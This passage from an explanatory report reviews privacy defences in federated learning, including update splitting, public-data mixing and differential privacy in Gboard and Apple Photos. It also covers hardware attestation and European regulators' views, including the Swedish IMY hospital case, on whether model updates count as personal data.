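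Ren and Zhang also argue that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with a corresponding amount of noise. This can't be right under the usual definition of differential privacy, because at a similarity of 0.1 the defended gradient is always exactly ten times as long as the true one. If adding one person's data changes the length of the true gradient, the outputs with and without that person never coincide, and no finite ε can bound the difference between them.

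*ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on splitting updates. Each client cuts its update into pieces and sends each piece to a different aggregator. Other clients' devices serve as the aggregators. Each aggregator averages the pieces it receives, and combining these averages gives the same model as ordinary FedAvg. Clients can also compress their updates before splitting them.

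This defence did face both the attack by Yue and colleagues and an adaptive attack, which accounts for how the defence transforms the gradient. Compression alone did not stop reconstruction, but splitting an update between just two aggregators left the images badly distorted. When an attacker tried to tell whether particular film reviews were in the training data, splitting reduced the attacker's accuracy from 68% to 57%, and adding compression reduced it to 56%. An attacker who saw only the final model also reached 56%. The language model itself lost almost no accuracy.

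*ERIS* proves a bound on leakage that is proportional to the number of entries an aggregator sees. The bound is most useful when the information is spread thinly across entries, as the details of a photograph are. A user's offset appears in many entries, and a small sample of them may be enough to reveal it. With 50 aggregators, each one sees about 33,000 of the 1.65 million parameters in the paper's CIFAR-10 model. Orekondy and colleagues identified photographers from 19,000 parameters and did far better than chance at identifying Yelp reviewers from 128. Fenoglio and colleagues tested reconstruction and membership of single records, so it is still unknown how well a piece of an update identifies a user. Aggregators that cooperate can also combine their pieces.

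### Mixing in public data

Orekondy and colleagues tried to disguise the user's offset before training begins. Their main method uses a clustering algorithm to sort a large collection of labelled examples, such as an open dataset or data scraped from the internet, into groups of similar content. Each user picks one group at random and adds examples from it to their own data. For example, someone who mostly photographs cars might add sports pictures. The method needs no trusted intermediary, and users can choose how much to add.

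The researchers compared this defence with adding public examples from all groups, replacing some of a user's data with public examples, and adding noise to updates. They tested against their strongest attacker, who holds a random half of each user's data. On OpenImages, with 327 users and 500 groups, using this defence to add half as many images as the user already had cut the attacker's average precision by 75% with little loss of model accuracy. Adding images from all groups cut it by 45%, and replacing half the user's images cut it by 67%. But replacement lowered the model's performance by more than a quarter on the other three datasets, where the public examples differed more from the users' own.

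Even after a 75% reduction, the attack's average precision is about 13, more than 40 times chance, compared with 53.7, or 175 times chance, without a defence. The public images for this test also came from OpenImages itself, which made them unusually good substitutes for users' photographs. The extra data sometimes improved the model, but it has to be labelled and lengthens training by half.

In most cases, adding noise greatly reduced accuracy for a small gain in privacy. The same was true of DP-FedAvg, which clips updates and adds noise to protect whole users. These results are expected with small cohorts. The datasets had between 53 and 327 users, a tenth of whom trained in each round, so the noise was averaged over at most about 33 updates. The results are therefore weak evidence about a deployment with thousands of phones per round.

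Mixing works differently from noise because it adds a false habit to the real one. If a user with offset $u_k$ adds a fraction $\alpha$ of public examples whose own offset is $v$, a single FedSGD gradient has the offset

$$\frac{u_k + \alpha v}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, two thirds of the user's offset remains. Suppose the user's offset is (6, 0) and the public group's is (0, 12). The mixture is (4, 4), and an attacker who knows another user with the offset (5, 5) would pick the wrong person. But an attacker who knows the public group's offset can subtract its share, (0, 4), leaving (4, 0), which points in the same direction as the user's real offset.

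The server has access to the public collection and may have supplied it. An adaptive attacker could sort the collection into the same groups, mix each group with a target's auxiliary data and train the classifier on the resulting updates. With 500 groups, the attacker would have to simulate up to 500 versions of each target, which would take a lot of computation but be feasible. Orekondy and colleagues do not report testing such an attack. They describe the mixing as happening on the anonymous device, so their classifier appears to have been trained only on unmixed data, like the static attackers of Li and colleagues.

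Users would also have to decide how long to keep the same group of added data. Orekondy and colleagues have them mix it in once, before taking part. A constant group of sports pictures, for example, then adds a lasting pattern to the user's data, which could help a server link one phone's updates across rounds. Choosing a new group each time would avoid this, but the false patterns would tend to average out over linked updates while the user's real pattern remained.

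Mixing does little to protect individual photographs. It makes the batch larger, which hinders gradient matching, but an attacker who recovers images exactly could compare them with the public collection and discard the matches.

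## Protections in deployed systems and the view of regulators

Google's keyboard and Apple's Photos app both use differential privacy. Google trains the keyboard's language models on updates from phones, like the updates targeted by the attacks described so far. Apple only counts the kinds of photograph people take at popular places, so phones send no model updates for this feature.

### Google's keyboard

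In February 2022, Google released a Spanish next-word model for Gboard with a formal privacy guarantee, which *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes as a first in production. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty such models and announces that all future neural language models for Gboard must have a guarantee.

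At least 6,500 phones contribute to each round. Google uses a noise multiplier of 7 and correlates the noise between rounds, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on picking phones at random, which would be difficult because phones aren't always available. A timer on each phone prevents the phone from contributing again for 48 to 144 hours.

Google mainly reports the privacy loss as a number called $\rho$. For Gaussian noise, $\sqrt{2\rho}$ is the most that one phone can change the results of a whole training run, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The last column below, calculated from $\rho$, gives the lowest possible error rate for an attacker trying to tell whether a phone took part, if the attacker already knows everything else, including what the phone would have sent. The re-ranking models reorder candidate words while somebody types.

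| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most contributions per phone | ρ | ε (δ = 10⁻¹⁰) | Attacker's lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, US English | 13 million or more | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.49 | 36% |
| Re-ranking, Russian | 6.6 million | 870 | 3 | 0.32 | 5.13 | 34% |
| Re-ranking, British English | 2.4 million | 1,220 | 5 | 0.89 | 9.01 | 25% |
| Next word, European Portuguese | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.69 | 17% |

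An ε of 13.69 allows the attacker's odds to rise by a factor of nearly 900,000, but only in extremely rare outcomes. In a typical run, even this well-informed attacker's odds would rise by a factor of about six.

Speakers of less common languages get weaker protection because there are fewer phones to draw on. With 830,000 phones and 6,500 in each round, Google runs out of new phones after about 127 rounds, but some phones contributed again after only 54. Where there are enough phones, a longer timer between a phone's contributions helps. For the Spanish model, lengthening it from 24 to 144 hours helped cut $\rho$ from 0.81 to 0.35.

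The noise had little effect on accuracy. In live tests of the US English model, people picked the suggested words 0.39% less often than with a network trained without differential privacy, and in Brazil they picked them slightly more often. These are averages, however, and the FLAIR results suggest that accuracy would fall first for rare words.

### What Google's guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to each device separately, so it is weaker for a person who takes part with more than one. When someone helps train the European Portuguese model on both a phone and a tablet, the attacker's lowest error rate falls from 17% to about 3%.

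Each guarantee also covers only one training run. For British English, $\rho$ is 0.48 for the next-word model and 0.89 for the re-ranking model, so a phone that helps to train both has a total of 1.37. Retraining either model later would add more. Xu and colleagues give no total across models and leave out the privacy loss from tuning the training settings and choosing the final version.

The guarantee does not protect updates from Google. Only the next-word models for US English and for Spanish in Spain used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. For the other models, the server received individual updates, and users had to trust Google to add the noise and not to misuse them.

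Google could use the embedding layer changes in those updates to learn which words a user typed. Gboard's vocabularies of about 10,000 to 30,000 words limit this exposure, because a password or an unusual surname outside them has no entry of its own. Clipping doesn't hide the words, because an entry of zero stays zero when the phone scales down the update.

Even with secure aggregation, the server receives the exact sum of the phones' updates before it adds noise, and 6,500 phones are too few to provide a formal privacy guarantee without that noise. The formula of Ngo and colleagues would put the most distinguishable pair of updates at least 38 standard deviations apart, even for the smallest Gboard model, which has 2.4 million parameters.

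### Apple's photo and email features

Apple's Photos app picks cover pictures for collections of a user's photographs, partly based on which scenes are popular at each place. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains how Apple learns which scenes are popular from users who have agreed to share analytics and who store precise locations with their photographs.

Each phone labels its own photographs. It picks one pair of a place and a category at random, such as Central Park and "person", and writes it as a list of 0s with a single 1 at the position for that pair. The phone flips each entry with some probability, splits the result into two shares that are meaningless on their own, and encrypts each share for a different server. Each server adds the shares from the whole cohort and releases only the total. Combining the two totals gives a noisy count for every pair.

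Suppose 150,000 phones take part, the cohort size Apple used, and each entry flips with an illustrative probability of 10%. If 3,000 phones picked a certain pair, about 2,700 of them report a one, and so do about 14,700 of the others. The operator knows the flipping rate, so it can use the total of 17,400 to estimate that 3,000 phones picked the pair, with a standard error of about 145. A pair that only 50 phones picked would be indistinguishable from the noise. This explains why Apple found that it could detect only the strongest patterns when it relied on noise added on the phone alone. Adding up the shares under encryption allows less noise for the same protection. Apple used the system to estimate how common 4.5 million pairs were, across 1.5 million places.

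Anyone with both servers' keys could read each phone's list, but the list would still contain the noise the phone added. Both servers also add noise, so that users need not trust either one alone to add it. As with Gboard, the guarantee covers one result at a time. Apple leaves accounting for privacy loss across several sets of counts to future work.

Apple uses a similar method to learn about email. It writes artificial messages and sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone compares the summaries with a few recent emails and chooses the closest summary. Apple learns which summaries the phones chose most often, but not which one any particular phone chose.

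These designs avoid most of the attacks on updates, because a phone sends one noisy choice instead of millions of numbers computed from all its data. This is enough for Apple's purpose, which is only to collect counts. Training a model such as Siri's speech recogniser, for which Apple does use federated learning, requires much more information from each phone.

### Hardware that outsiders can check

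Google has published its core code for adding noise, but a phone in the older system can't verify that the server runs it. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that basic federated systems offer little protection against a malicious operator, and that local differential privacy requires too much noise. They instead propose a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's data secret even from the machine's owner.

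This helps only if the phone can check which program will receive its data. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system for computing statistics across phones in which each phone makes this check. The operator publishes the program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program. The server's hardware then proves to the phone which program it is running. The phone compares that program's hash with the published one, checks the program's settings and uploads its data only if both checks pass.

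In 2024, Daly and colleagues described a prototype in which the phone encrypts its upload and approves a fixed set of processing steps, and the server can decrypt the upload only to carry out those steps. Phones no longer have to be online at the same time for their data to be combined. The design could be used to train large language models. Google's newest Gboard system, which trains on encrypted uploads, follows this approach.

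Users still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, because a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key would make the proof worthless. They also depend on the phone software that checks the proof, which may come from the same company that runs the server. Someone independent also has to read the published program to check that it adds enough noise, because a matching hash shows only that the server runs that program.

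An attacker who defeats the hardware in Google's newest system could get the training data itself, rather than just the updates exposed by a server breach in ordinary federated averaging.

### How the attacks compare with real conditions

The table compares these systems with experiments described earlier. The Gboard rows are for the 2023 models.

| System or experiment | What the server sees | Participants | Times each takes part |
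|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, most models | Individual updates | At least 6,500 per round | At most 3 to 8 |
| Gboard, two models with secure aggregation | Exact sums | At least 6,500 per round | At most 2 or 4 |
| Apple Photos | Noisy sums, one item per phone | 150,000 | Once per set of counts |
| Orekondy and colleagues, recognising people | Individual updates | 53 to 327 people | Many |
| Valadi and colleagues, reconstructing images | One update, usually from one image | 1 | Once |
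| Ngo and colleagues, telling two updates apart | An exact sum | 60 to 90 per round | Once |
| Kerkouche and colleagues, finding who has an image | Exact sums | 10 of 50 per round | About 60 |

The first row comes closest to the conditions of the strongest attacks because the server receives each update separately. Recognising one person among 6,500 would be harder than in the experiments, but connection logs could already show the operator which phone sent the update.

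With secure aggregation, the conditions are far less favourable to an attacker. The method of Kerkouche and colleagues would need about 1.7 million rounds even for European Portuguese, the smallest group, but Google trained its next-word model in that language for only 530 rounds.

### Whether an update is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, not to anonymous information. If a company could show that its updates and models were anonymous, the regulation would not apply to them, but it would still apply to the training on the phone.

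In 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, when an AI model counts as anonymous. The Board's opinion (EDPB, 2024) covers AI models in general. According to a summary in The Fine Print's *When Is It Legitimate to Process Personal Data To Develop AI Models* (2025), anonymity is judged case by case, and a model can qualify only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it. *AI and federated learning*, written by the law firm Hogan Lovells for drug developers, applies the same case-by-case test to model updates.

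In their *TechDispatch* on federated learning, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) warn against assuming that updates or the resulting models are anonymous (EDPS and AEPD, 2025). They say that whoever is responsible for the system should assess, before it starts, whether someone could extract information about an individual from what the devices exchange. They expect that reconstructing the original data will be impossible in most cases, but want the assessment to cover the updates as well as the finished model. The paper is not an official EDPS policy position.

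A server can extract information about a person without reconstructing any training data, for example by counting labels from an update's last layer or inferring the user's gender. On phones, that information concerns one user, whom the operator may be able to identify from the connection. An unprotected update from a phone is therefore hard to describe as anonymous, even if gradient inversion fails on it. A sum of updates from thousands of phones, with enough noise added, is much easier to describe as anonymous, though the regulators have not set a value of ε that would be sufficient.

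### The Swedish hospital project

Region Halland, a regional healthcare provider in Sweden, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In autumn 2022 they asked IMY, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, for legal guidance. IMY published its conclusions in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), or "Federated machine learning between two healthcare providers".

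IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' records. It was concerned that the weights (the model's parameters) the providers exchanged might retain patient data, and that either provider could then try to extract the other's data from the combined model. The providers estimated that this would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work. IMY called such extraction "possible, albeit cumbersome" and concluded that the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other. Swedish law generally makes patient data secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied.

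Valadi and colleagues attribute this conclusion to gradient inversion, but IMY's report describes two other attacks, both on the combined model. In the first, membership inference, a provider tests whether particular records were in the training data, then excludes its own records. With only two participants, any remaining match must come from the other provider. With millions of phones, it could come from any of the other phones.

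The second attack, model inversion, changes the values in an invented record until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY took such a prediction as a sign that the record was probably in the training data. This is weak evidence, because a good model should also give a high probability for a typical high-risk patient whose record was not in the training data. The project tested the technique without real patient data, and IMY's report gives no measured success rate for either attack.

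The case also differs from phone training in that both clients were institutions with many patients each, and the data were tables of values such as age, sex and length of stay. IMY stressed that its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning, and it suggested simpler models, less overtraining and differential privacy as possible measures.

According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result. *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data* (2025), by AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the project, states IMY's view more strongly than IMY's own report does. It says that nobody could assess the probability of a leak, so the models had to count as personal data. AI Sweden and its partners, including both healthcare providers, started LeakPro to estimate that probability. AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment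 tool* (2026) announced in March that a second phase would also aim to measure how much harm a leak could do.

Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish position has since become more favourable to the technology, provided that projects assess the specific risks. The underlying legal view appears to have changed little. In a presentation on generative AI, IMY says that models may have learned personal data and that users normally need to consider data protection law. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, a later IMY report refers readers to the European board's opinion for models trained on personal data.

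### Whether a real leak has occurred

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone recovering a phone user's data from updates in a deployed federated system. IMY, the EDPS and the AEPD do not cite one. AI Sweden notes that researchers have mainly observed leaks from AI models in laboratory conditions that often favour the attacker.

The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. Users would have no way to notice an operator analysing the updates it received, because this would leave no trace on their phones. A leak would probably become public only if an employee reported it, an auditor found it or the attacker published the data.
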